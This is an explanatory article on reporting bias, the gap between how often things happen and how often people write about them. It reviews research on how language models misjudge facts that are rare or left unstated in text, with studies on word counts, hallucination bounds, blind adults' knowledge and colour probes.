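# How language models misjudge facts that people rarely write down

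## What do people leave out when they write?

In roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears 2.84 million times and "breathed" 0.73 million times. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used counts like these in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* to warn anyone building programs that learn about the world by reading. A program that assumed events happen as often as they are mentioned would rank murder as more common than breathing. Language models, which learn mostly from writing, face the same problem on a much larger scale.

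A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next in a text. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. The predictions are scored against what the writer wrote, whether or not the text reflects the world accurately. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, ratings and tasks to turn it into an assistant that answers questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining, though more computing power for pretraining also continues to help. Pretraining still supplies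 most of the text a model is exposed to, so gaps in the written record enter at that stage.

Reporting bias is the difference between how often things happen or are true in the world and how often people write about them. A collection of true sentences can still be badly skewed, because people choose which true sentences to write. Gordon and Van Durme trace the skew to two pressures on anyone who communicates, which are to be interesting and to be informative to people who already share their general knowledge.

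### Informative and interesting

The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated talk as a cooperative activity with rules that speakers mostly follow without thinking. One of these rules, the maxim of quantity, is to say as much as the exchange requires and no more. Grice compared this to helping someone mend a car. If the person needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, not two or six.

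The teaching slides *Bias in Text* (Rudinger, 2017) give an example of each way to break the rule. A friend asks what you are doing while you read a paper for class. "Breathing, and occasionally blinking" is true but tells the friend too little. Answering that you are reading a paper for class, and that it is on recycled paper and poorly stapled, tells the friend too much. In ordinary conversation, people leave out details like the breathing and the staples.

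Grice was not sure about the "no more" half of the maxim, because saying too much might only waste time and a separate rule, "be relevant", might already cover it. People also don't follow it strictly. The psychology paper *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?* reports that colour words a listener doesn't need in order to pick out an object are common in speech between adults and even more common in speech to children. So the maxim describes a tendency that is strong enough to show up across a trillion words but does not reliably predict what any single sentence will include.

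People's preference for writing about interesting things is easier to measure, because some subjects have good records of real frequencies. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared fifteen causes of death in the United States in 2023 with the share of articles mentioning each in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. The terrorism ratio rests on only 16 deaths, so a few more or fewer would change it greatly, but the figure for heart disease and cancer rests on far more deaths. The three outlets differed far less from one another than from the death records, which suggests that the mismatch comes more from what readers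 and editors find newsworthy than from politics. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so covering those deaths would mean repeating much the same story daily.

### The counts from a trillion words

Gordon and Van Durme used phrase counts that Google had published from a trillion words of web text, along with the output of Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims. For example, it turns a sentence about somebody's eyes into "a person may have eyes". Knext had produced 73 million distinct claims from sources including newswire, Wikipedia, out-of-copyright books and blogs.

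| Word or phrase | Mentions in web text | Times Knext extracted a matching claim |
|---|---|---|
| eye(s), after "his", "her", "my" or "your" | 18,455,030 | 934,721 |
| spleen, after the same words | 47,216 | 1,568 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

Nearly everyone has both eyes and a spleen, yet the web text mentions eyes about 390 times as often. It mentions people being late fifteen times as often as being on time. Other comparisons in the study show the same pattern. For example, plane crashes are mentioned more often than motorcycle crashes, which are far more common. "Won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Embarrassment about losing cannot be the whole reason, because neutral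 phrases such as "ran in the race" and "entered the race" add up to only 22,512. Even for the Academy Awards, where a nomination is itself an honour, "won" occurs 15,098 times and "nominated for" 4,551.

These are counts of words, so they are an imperfect guide to how often events happen. One murder can produce thousands of mentions, and some of the murders mentioned are fictional. "Breathed" also misses other ways of writing about breath. Adding "inhaled" (984,613) and "exhaled" (168,985) brings the total to about 1.9 million, still well short of "murdered", but "murdered" has synonyms too. The method of extraction also matters. In Knext's output, breathing comes out ahead of murder, partly because the program discarded any claim about murder that lacked a victim. Gordon and Van Durme set out only to show that the bias exists and can be large, and the spleen example is enough for that. Establishing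 how widespread the bias is would take real-world frequencies for a great range of events and properties, which nobody had.

They then offered five hypotheses about what people report.

1. The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the point of what they say. People mention a blue pencil and a man with one leg, and pass over the yellow pencil and the man with two.
2. The more people value something, the more likely they are to mention it, even when it is no surprise. Reports of a forest fire give the homes destroyed and the people killed, and seldom the number of chipmunks.
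3. Unusual facts also go unmentioned if they are trivial. A scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy, but it hardly ever matters enough to report.
4. The bias varies by genre. Sports pages over-report matches compared with crimes or business news, and other publications have their own favourites.
5. Some knowledge that people need in order to understand anything at all never gets stated, often because they acquired it before they could speak. Nobody can grab a thing that is out of reach, and people cannot walk through walls.

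The hypotheses can make conflicting predictions, as they do for hair colour. The first predicts that people will leave brown hair unmentioned because it is expected, while the second predicts that they will mention it because they care about how others look. In the Google counts, "brown hair" appears more often than "red hair" (594,997 to 382,989), but red hair is so much rarer that its share of the mentions is still far higher than its share of the population.

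Gordon and Van Durme illustrated these ideas more than they tested them. Romero and Razniewski (2022) later tested a version of the fourth in *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* They reasoned that people who write for small children can assume less and so must spell out more. From a large crowdsourced list, they took 4,245 everyday properties of 638 things, such as an alligator being long or green, and counted how often different collections of text stated them. Books for children aged one to six stated them about three times as often per sentence as general web text, and five times as often per word. In books for readers of about twelve to fourteen, the rate was barely above that of the web. Apparently writers stop explaining the ordinary world quite early, once they can count on the reader to know it. Books for small children also supply very little text. The 496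 in the study came to 2 megabytes, while the web collection came to about 305 gigabytes.

### What people say aloud

Speech provides a more direct test of the first hypothesis, that people leave out what is expected. *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical* (Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky, 2020) used recordings from the homes of 64 Chicago-area families, made every four months while the child was between 14 and 58 months old. The researchers took 1,901 pairs of a concrete adjective and a concrete noun from the parents' 641,402 utterances, and asked people online how often the adjective is true of the thing, from "never" (1) to "always" (7). "Wooden shoe" scored 2.25, "red onion" 3.75 and "dirty garbage" 6.5.

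When talking to small children, parents mostly did not describe what things are normally like. Weighted by how often each pair came up, the ratings averaged about three quarters of a point below the middle of the scale, which stood for "about half the time". The average was below the middle at every age, but closer to it for the youngest children, whose parents named typical features somewhat more often. *Remarkable Features*, a doctoral dissertation (Bergey, 2023), enlarged the set to 4,779 pairs and added informal conversations among British adults. The average rating was 0.93 of a point below the middle for adults talking to adults and 0.85 below for parents talking to children. It was also below the middle for the children's own speech.

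Both studies counted only the adjectives people used, not the objects they were talking about. Some of the tilt towards unusual colours could arise simply because a carrot has many more possible unusual colours than usual ones. Laboratory studies that Bergey cites avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the object. In those studies, people almost always mention the colour when asked to refer to a blue banana, but almost never when asked to refer to a yellow one.

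People also leave out the obvious when they write. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, points out that "green banana" is a more likely pair of words than "yellow banana". Romero and Razniewski found fires described as cold 238 times and as hot 173 times in the English Wikipedia. The counts are word matches, so they presumably include titles and figures of speech, but a reader who had never stood near a fire couldn't easily know that.

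### Reasons a fact goes unwritten

People leave out some facts because they are expected. Others go unwritten because of who knows them, or because of the effort or risk of writing them down.

- Too obvious: people who write that they paid for a book do not add that they then owned it.
- Too trivial: which shoe somebody put on first this morning. It would be news to everyone else, and nobody wants it.
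- Hard to put into words: how firmly to hold an egg so that it neither slips nor cracks. A cook can demonstrate the grip in a second, and "firmly but gently" conveys very little of it.
- Known only locally: which of the two roads out of a village floods first. A few hundred people know, and they tell newcomers in person.
- Spoken only among insiders: how many weeks a building crew privately adds to a certain supplier's delivery dates. The written schedule has the supplier's date on it.
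- Unflattering or secret: how often the cooks in a restaurant serve food that fell on the floor. The people who know have good reason to keep quiet.
- Too recent: the shop on the corner closed last week, and every page that mentions it still gives its opening hours. Gordon and Van Durme raised the same problem with the American presidency, since text calling George Bush the president remained plentiful after Barack Obama had taken office.
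- Known to people who publish little: how much of a shift a hospital porter spends waiting for lifts. Every porter could say, but the people who write about hospitals are mostly doctors, managers and researchers.

Several of these can apply to one fact. The porter's wait is also fairly trivial, and a hospital might not care to advertise it.

Some reasons on this list have stronger evidence than others. Counts and ratings support the claim that people skip the obvious, and the news figures show that deaths that do not make a story get little coverage. Knowledge that stays in a village or on a building site is much harder to study this way, because researchers cannot search text for a phrase that nobody typed. The case for those reasons rests on ordinary experience of how people pass on such knowledge.

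A record that leaves out whole groups of people can lead to false conclusions, even if every entry in it is correct. Douglas Lenat led the project to build Cyc, a store of general knowledge that its builders entered largely by hand. He recalled that Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it held from earlier times were famous. It had no entries for ordinary people from those times, such as farmers and laundresses.

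The reason people omit a fact also affects whether their writing hints at it. People who leave out a fact because it is obvious usually still rely on it. For example, someone who writes "both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs. But people who live near the road that floods first may never write anything that implies it does.

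## How does a gap in the text become an error, and when can a model fill it?

A short calculation connects what happens to what people write about it. The reporting rate of an event is the average number of written mentions that one occurrence produces. Multiplying the number of occurrences by the reporting rate gives the number of mentions, so for any two kinds of event, A and B:

> odds of A against B in text = odds of A against B in the world × (reporting rate of A ÷ reporting rate of B)

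Gordon and Van Durme provide figures for testing this. They compare American transport statistics for 2006 with phrase counts from web text of about the same date.

| Type of crash | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Car crashes outnumbered plane crashes by about 52,000 to 1 in reality but by only 2.9 to 1 in the text. On these figures, the average plane crash got about 18,000 times as many mentions as the average car crash. That number is only an illustration, because the crashes come from one country in one year, while the web pages also mention crashes from other countries, other decades and films. The count of 83 plane crashes includes any event that damaged the plane, but it also looks too low to cover small private aircraft.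 Adding those would bring the 18,000 figure down considerably, though it would still be far above 1.

Reading more text of the same kind does not correct the error. A bigger collection gives a more exact estimate of 2.9 to 1, but that is still the wrong figure for how much more common car crashes are. The error can't be detected from the counts either, because they would show the same ratio if car crashes really were 2.9 times as common and people reported both kinds equally.

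A reader needs another source, such as a page of transport statistics, to separate how often something happens from how often people report it when it does. Language models are trained on pages like that too, so a model can learn both how often something happens and how often it is mentioned. During pretraining, the frequency of mentions is usually the useful one, because the model is predicting what a writer will put next. Gordon and Van Durme make a similar point about programs that parse sentences, which need data on how often writers make "cat" the subject of "meow", not on how often cats meow. Only experiments can show which frequency a model relies on when somebody asks it about the world.

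### Wrong frequency, missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model makes a wrong-frequency error when it has learned that something occurs but misjudges how common or typical it is. Unequal reporting rates can cause this, as with the crashes. In a missing-knowledge error, the model never learned the fact because no text stated or implied it.

Unused knowledge is a fact that the model states correctly when asked directly but does not apply to a task that depends on it. For example, a model might say that fountain-pen ink runs in the rain, and then recommend a fountain pen for labelling outdoor plant pots. The fact is in the training text, but people who write about labelling plants may never have thought to mention it.

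An experimenter can tell these errors apart by testing the same fact in several ways. For example, to test whether a model knows that bread dough rises more slowly in a cold room, the experimenter makes four requests, each in a fresh conversation so that one answer does not influence the next.

1. Does dough rise more slowly in a cold room than in a warm one?
2. Roughly how much longer does it take at 15°C than at 25°C?
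3. Plan a morning's baking in an unheated cabin in winter.
4. Plan the same morning, given that dough rises more slowly in the cold and by how much.

| Error | Does it happen? | How much, or how often? | Task that depends on it | Same task, fact supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong frequency | Right | Wrong | Wrong if the amount matters | Right |
| Missing knowledge | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
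| Unused knowledge | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

Each request needs several wordings. The yes-or-no question also needs some false versions, because otherwise a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. Few if any published studies seem to make all of these comparisons on the same facts.

Supplying the missing fact helps to check whether a model can do the task at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that an added fact would not obviously fix, because the question already contained the information needed. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its working before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1.

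An older experiment nearly separates missing knowledge from misjudged frequency. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested which sentence in each of 1,215 pairs five early language models assigned a higher probability. The models almost always gave a possible event, such as a teacher buying a laptop, a higher probability than an impossible one, such as a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent when both events were possible but one was unlikely, as with a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny.

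A model that spots impossible events more reliably than unlikely ones may still know how rare the unlikely ones are. The probability it gives a sentence is an estimate of what people would write, and a boy tutoring his nanny is unusual enough to be worth writing about. The model could therefore fail to rate that sentence below one about a nanny tutoring a boy. The impossible events were also easier to spot, because most of them had an object doing something only a person does.

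### Facts that appear only once

A model that lacks a fact can say so or produce a false statement that sounds right, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model must produce false statements at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

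The proof uses a method of Alan Turing's, published by I. J. Good in 1953, for estimating how likely the next item in a series is to be new. The estimate is the share of items so far that have appeared only once. Kalai and Vempala apply this to posts about who ate what, where and why. If 500 of 1,000 such posts each report a lunch that no other post mentions, about half of future posts will report lunches that are not in the collection. If a model imitates the posts faithfully, about half of the lunches it reports must also be ones it has never read about. It can't tell which of these took place, and vastly more of the possible lunches are false than true, so nearly all of that half will be false.

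The proof assumes the following.

- The facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the training text helps to settle whether they are true.
- The training documents are independent samples from a source that does not change. Each contains at most one such fact, and none contains a falsehood.
- The model is calibrated, so the statements it generates with a given probability turn up in real text about that often. Any miscalibration lowers the rate that the proof guarantees.
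- No unread statement stands out as far more probable than the rest.
- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber the facts.

Real training text contains many falsehoods, which should lead to more errors. The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more restrictive. Kalai and Vempala point out that it excludes arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. They also see no statistical reason for models to invent research article titles, since a real title usually appears in several places. Models did invent them, so something else must cause those errors, perhaps too little capacity to store so many titles. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis, distinguishes two consequences of the result. A calibrated model must make some false statements once the chance of meeting a new fact exceeds a small error term, and its rate of false statements then roughly equals that chance.

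The original proof covers a model that writes freely rather than answering questions. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. They began with the easier task of judging whether a proposed answer is valid. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting every answer to which it gives more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes answers is then at least about twice its error rate as a judge. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the judge can do little better than chance on birthdays that the text never gave, so a model that offers dates for them will mostly be wrong.

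For arbitrary facts with one correct answer each, they proved that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

> error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 19% with a billion training examples. With a million, it guarantees only about 8%, because the square-root term subtracts nearly 12 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues also describe how to build a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above s, so nobody could strengthen the bound much without adding assumptions.

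The result applies to pretrained models, and a finished assistant does not have to behave like one. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". Post-training can move a model toward this behavior. They blame the remaining false answers largely on how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess always scores at least as well.

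This theory is hard to apply to facts that people hardly ever write down. It measures errors on the mixture of subjects that people write about, so a subject nobody mentions barely affects the result. But a user can still ask about such a subject, such as which of two village roads floods first. The 2025 proof assumes that questions come in the same proportions as in the training examples, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when they don't.

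### Clues in what people do write

Birthdays are arbitrary because they can't be inferred from anything else about a person. Obvious facts are easier to infer, and Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentences that imply them.

Some sentences, like "both my legs hurt", contain a presupposition, something the writer takes for granted and expects the reader to accept. "I forgot the money to buy groceries" presupposes that people buy things with money. Others report that something expected didn't happen. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses often break, and "I hadn't slept in days" only if people normally sleep every day or so. Still others implicitly deny a common assumption. Nobody would bother to write "the tree had no branches" if trees usually had none.

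Training to predict the next word encourages a model to learn these clues. After "I dropped the glass, but it", a likely continuation is "didn't break", rather than "didn't melt". Something that works like a list of what breaks when dropped helps the model make such predictions for many objects, even if no sentence in the collection states that glasses are fragile.

The clues are better at showing that something happens than how often it happens. People would say "but it didn't break" whether the thing breaks four times in five or one time in five. So such clues help more with missing knowledge than with wrong frequency. Some are also very weak. Gordon and Van Durme observe that "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests only that pencils are probably not always blue. Incidental mentions are also skewed, since writers still refer to a "plane that crashed" more often than to a "plane that landed".

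What people leave unsaid can also be evidence. Gordon and Van Durme describe work at Oregon State University on facts that writers skip because another fact makes them likely. A news writer who calls someone Canadian will probably not add that the person was born in Canada, but might well write "an Egyptian-born Canadian" of someone born in Egypt.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 Canadians in a set of stories were born in Canada, and that writers mention the birthplace of 5% of them and of half of the 20 born abroad. The stories then contain 4 mentions of birth in Canada and 10 of birth abroad, so a reader who only counts mentions will conclude that most Canadians are immigrants. A reader who knows how often writers mention each kind of birthplace can work out that 76 of the 86 people with no stated birthplace were born in Canada. For that reader, a missing birthplace raises the chance that a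 person was born in Canada from 80% to 88%.

But this reader had to know the habits already, and they can't be learned from counts of mentions. A model might learn them where complete records exist alongside ordinary prose, such as biographical tables that give everyone's birthplace and articles that mostly omit it.

### What an ideal predictor could work out

People avoid repeating the obvious regularly enough that the habit can be analyzed mathematically. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) used it in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* to ask whether a perfect predictor of text would contain information about which sentences entail others. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

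They began with an unrealistic speaker who picks at random from all the sentences that are true. After saying "I have two cats", this speaker is as likely to say "I have a cat" as to repeat "I have two cats", because both are certain to be true. A sentence that could be false, such as "I have a dog", is less likely than the repetition. Comparing the two probabilities is therefore enough to tell whether the first sentence entails the next.

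The main proof concerns speakers who are closer to Grice's picture of conversation. They prefer sentences that give the listener more information and cost less effort to say, and repeating what the listener already knows gains them nothing. For such speakers, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when:

> p(x, then y) ÷ p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) ÷ p(y, then stop)

Here p is the probability of a sequence in text. On the right-hand side, the speaker either says y twice or says it once and stops. The second y carries no information, so the ratio depends only on the effort of saying it. If the left-hand side has the same value, y must also carry no information after x, which means that x entails y.

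This applies to a predictor whose probabilities are all exactly right. Merrill and colleagues estimated how much text the test would need if it were run by counting sentences. Four-word sentences would require about 10 billion sentences of text, roughly the amount used to train the early model GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would require ten million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but the test also depends on the probability of saying the same thing twice in a row. People seldom do that, so getting this probability right does little to reduce a model's training error. The test did distinguish entailments in an artificial language with seven possible utterances and a world with three possible states. A later erratum to the proof added that pairs of nearly contradictory sentences can also pass the test.

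*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on ordinary English, using probabilities from models including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The test picked out entailments well above chance on several standard collections of sentence pairs, and did better with models that were better at predicting text. But the pattern on those collections was the reverse of what the theory predicts. The theory predicts that people will avoid a sentence that follows from what they have just said, and the models gave such sentences relatively high scores. Only some constructions, such as sentences joined by "and" or "or", matched the theory.

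The test probably gave the opposite of the predicted result because people repeat themselves more than the theory assumes. Merrill, Wu and colleagues searched books, news, Wikipedia, reviews and question-and-answer pages for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. Between 0.2% and 1.9% did, depending on the source, while they roughly calculated that speakers who avoid redundancy would produce such sentences less than 0.01% of the time. Of the examples they classified, 44% were repetitions, like a reviewer complaining a second time that a beer came with a lemon instead of an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. Speakers may find a conclusion easier to state after giving the reasons for it, which could explain the reversed result, though not why "and" and "or" were exceptions. The models' probability estimates might also have been systematically wrong.

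Without labelled examples, the models had learned something about which statements follow from others. The proof does not explain how, because it assumes that people write more economically than they do.

### What blind adults know about animals

People born blind also have to learn about some things without observing them. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 such adults with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. In one task, participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into groups by shape, skin texture or colour. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the two groups' sortings matched at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour.

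Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted people agreed most about animals' shapes, and concluded that blind people mostly infer appearance from what kind of animal something is. A person who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which was easiest to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour groups in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their labels for shapes were long and varied.

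The errors support this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, 45% said that rhinos do and 30% said that elephants do, a reasonable guess for large land mammals. Over 95% of sighted participants said that these animals have skin. When asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich differs most in shape from the other two, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Inferring from an animal's kind was sometimes more accurate than relying on sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted participants said that sharks have skin.

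One weakness in the argument about colour is that Kim and colleagues measured how easily sighted people can describe a colour when asked, not how often they mention it unasked. They knew of no evidence that people talk about animals' colours less than their shapes. But speakers tend to leave out typical colours, so blind people may seldom hear that a hippo is grey. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) made a similar argument in their reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. If they are right, the poor result for colour is partly due to reporting bias and doesn't show that blind people make little use of descriptions. The errors about fur are harder to explain that way.

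A later experiment avoided the problem by asking about something that people rarely describe. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that need them for their purpose, and the difference was equally large in each group. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children, and that colours catch a child's attention. A version of GPT-4 trained only on text gave similar estimates, though it agreed with people less closely than the blind and sighted participants agreed with each other.

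Blind adults are an imperfect model of a program that has only read, because they have handled cats and toy elephants and know from touch what fur is. Still, their results show that people can work out many facts that nobody told them, provided that the facts depend on something they know. The results also show that someone who reasons from the general kind will be wrong about exceptions, like the hairless hippo, unless people mention them.

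### Yann LeCun's object on a table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the fact that people rarely write down obvious things. If somebody pushes a table with a phone lying on it, the phone moves too. LeCun argued that no text explains this, so no model trained only on text could ever know it, however large.

1. People learn how the physical world works mainly by observing it, starting before they can speak.
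2. Because everybody knows these things, nobody writes them down. No text states that an object on a table moves with the table.
3. A model trained only on text can learn only what the text contains.
4. Therefore no such model can know that the phone moves with the table.

LeCun defended the starting point in *Yann LeCun*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that babies can hardly act on the world, so they must learn about it mostly by watching, and that what they learn may be the basis of common sense. This matches Gordon and Van Durme's suggestion that some knowledge goes unstated because people acquire it before they have language.

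The claim that no text states the fact is bold, given how much text there is. Even if it is true, LeCun's argument depends on what "contains" means. If a text contains only what it states, a model can learn more than the text contains. In the dropped-glass example, a model can learn that glasses are fragile from sentences that don't state it. If a text also contains what it implies, LeCun needs the much stronger claim that no text even implies that things move with the table they are on. That is very hard to believe, because people write "don't bump the table, you'll spill my coffee" and "we carried the table outside with the plates still on it", which are hard to understand without knowing that fact. A model could also generalise to a phone on a table from the many descriptions of passengers in cars, cargo on ships and books on trolleys.

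Language models now answer the question about the table easily, so the prediction was wrong. But their success is poor evidence of how they do it, because LeCun put the missing sentence on the web by using the example in public, where later models could read it, and many current models learn from images as well as text. A better test would use a situation nobody has discussed and change the details so that the right answer changes, for example by hanging the phone from a hook just above the table.

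LeCun has not given up the general view. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes a later conversation in which he again put understanding the physical world first in a list of what intelligent behaviour requires. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports that LeCun also said such models are "just never going to get there" on everyday matters that need some common sense and planning. This claim is partly about whether a model can predict the consequences of its actions, a larger question than whether it knows one fact about tables.

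The argument is more convincing when limited to physical knowledge that leaves few traces in writing because nothing people write depends on it. Plenty of sentences imply that a phone on a table moves with the table, but hardly any imply how sharply someone can jerk the table before the phone slides off.

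## Do models think that newsworthy things are common?

Early language models exaggerated how often rare, dramatic events happen, even more than their training text did. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used American statistics to estimate how often actions ranging from breathing to being murdered occur in a person's lifetime. They compared these estimates with word counts from the web and with three models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. All three models are now obsolete, and this experiment, like the others below from before 2025, is mainly of historical interest.

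These models were not built to answer questions, so Shwartz and Choi gave them incomplete sentences such as "The person is ..." and recorded the probability of each verb. To compare the results with reality, they turned each list of frequencies into shares that add up to 1 and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lists:

> D = Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is an action's share in one list, q is its share in the other, and Σ means the sum over all the actions. D is 0 when the lists match and has no upper limit. The word counts were 2.94 away from the real frequencies, RoBERTa was 3.08 away, and BERT and GPT-2 were both 3.77 away. If the logarithms are natural, 2.94 means the shares are off by a factor of about 19 on average, and 3.77 means a factor of about 43.

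For some things that people do constantly but seldom mention, such as blinking and eating, the models' estimates were closer to the real frequencies than the word counts were. The models did worse on breathing and thinking, and they gave dying an even larger share than the web text did. BERT's top prediction for completing "The person is ..." was "killed". Each model's mistakes also matched the kind of text it was trained on. BERT, which was trained partly on Wikipedia and its many articles about dead people, overestimated dying, while RoBERTa, which was trained on web pages, overestimated being murdered or arrested.

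The test is harsher than it looks. A person breathes hundreds of millions of times and dies once, so any noticeable probability for "dying" is a large overestimate. People also rarely write "The person is breathing" unless there was some doubt about it, so a good predictor of text should give that sentence a low probability. Shwartz and Choi accept that the scores are not estimates of frequency, but point out that researchers often use them to judge plausibility.

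They also tested the kind of clue found in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break". Five models had to choose the likelier of two causes or outcomes, for example whether a girl who finds a bug in her cereal loses her appetite or pours milk into the bowl. At first the models scored only sentences that joined cause and effect with words like "so". Adding sentences with wording such as "yet somehow she did not" lowered accuracy for four of the five. In one added sentence that wrongly scored higher, a cook ran out of onions, yet for some reason the cook's eyes did not water. The models had learned the link between onions and tears, but the word "not" made little difference to their scores. Even without the added sentences, the best model was right only 61% of the time, and always giving the more common answer would have been right 55% of the time.

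### Yellow bananas

Colour is a cleaner test because people can say what colour things usually are. Shwartz and Choi also tested colours, but they took the correct answers from Wikipedia, where writers may have reasons to mention unusual colours. For *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) instead paid online workers to rate how often each of 521 objects comes in each of eleven colours. The ratings for lemons, for example, were 73% yellow.

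Paik and colleagues then counted colour words in Google's collection of digitised books. Writers put a colour directly before an object's name about 20% of the time if the object can be any colour, like a shirt, but less than 6% of the time if it has one typical colour, like a carrot. The colour most often used for an object in the books was the right answer for only 44% of the objects with one typical colour, and the language models did no better. The models' predictions also matched the colours in text more closely than the colours people reported. Models trained on pictures as well as text did better.

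A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

| Source of the answer | Approximate parameters | Correct for objects with one typical colour |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts in books | – | 43.9% |
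| RoBERTa | 335 million | 42.9% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40.4% |
| GPT-3, smallest version | 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest version | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM, largest version | 540 billion | 80.8% |

The GPT-3 and PaLM figures come from prompts that included five worked examples. Without examples, the largest GPT-3 got 71% and the largest PaLM 53%. The older models had a different advantage, because Paik and colleagues tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object.

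Better memory for pairs of words would not explain the improvement, because as PaLM grew, the correlation between its answers for all the objects and the human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation between its answers and the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. Some of the remaining errors may not be errors. When Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues looked at ten that the largest PaLM had made on objects with one typical colour, only one was clearly wrong, a claim that picnic baskets are red.

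They suggest two ways the models might have learned the typical colour without inferring anything about bananas. Longer passages may state the colour outright, which a count of two- and three-word phrases would miss. Or the models may have learned what "most" signals, because each prompt began with a phrase like "It is known that most bananas have the color", and people who write such a sentence usually go on to give the ordinary colour. If so, the larger models can separate statements about bananas in general from remarks about one banana. That gets around reporting bias, but only when the question makes clear which kind of statement is needed.

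The test also doesn't require a model to estimate frequencies. A model would pass whether it estimated that 60% or 95% of bananas are yellow.

### Laptops that buy teachers

Events are harder for models to judge. Using the sentence pairs described earlier, Kauf and colleagues found that five models scored the possible event higher than the impossible one in 93% to 98% of pairs. When both events were possible but one was unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, the models scored the likelier event higher in 74% to 84% of pairs. People rated the right sentence higher in 100% of the first kind of pair and 95% of the second.

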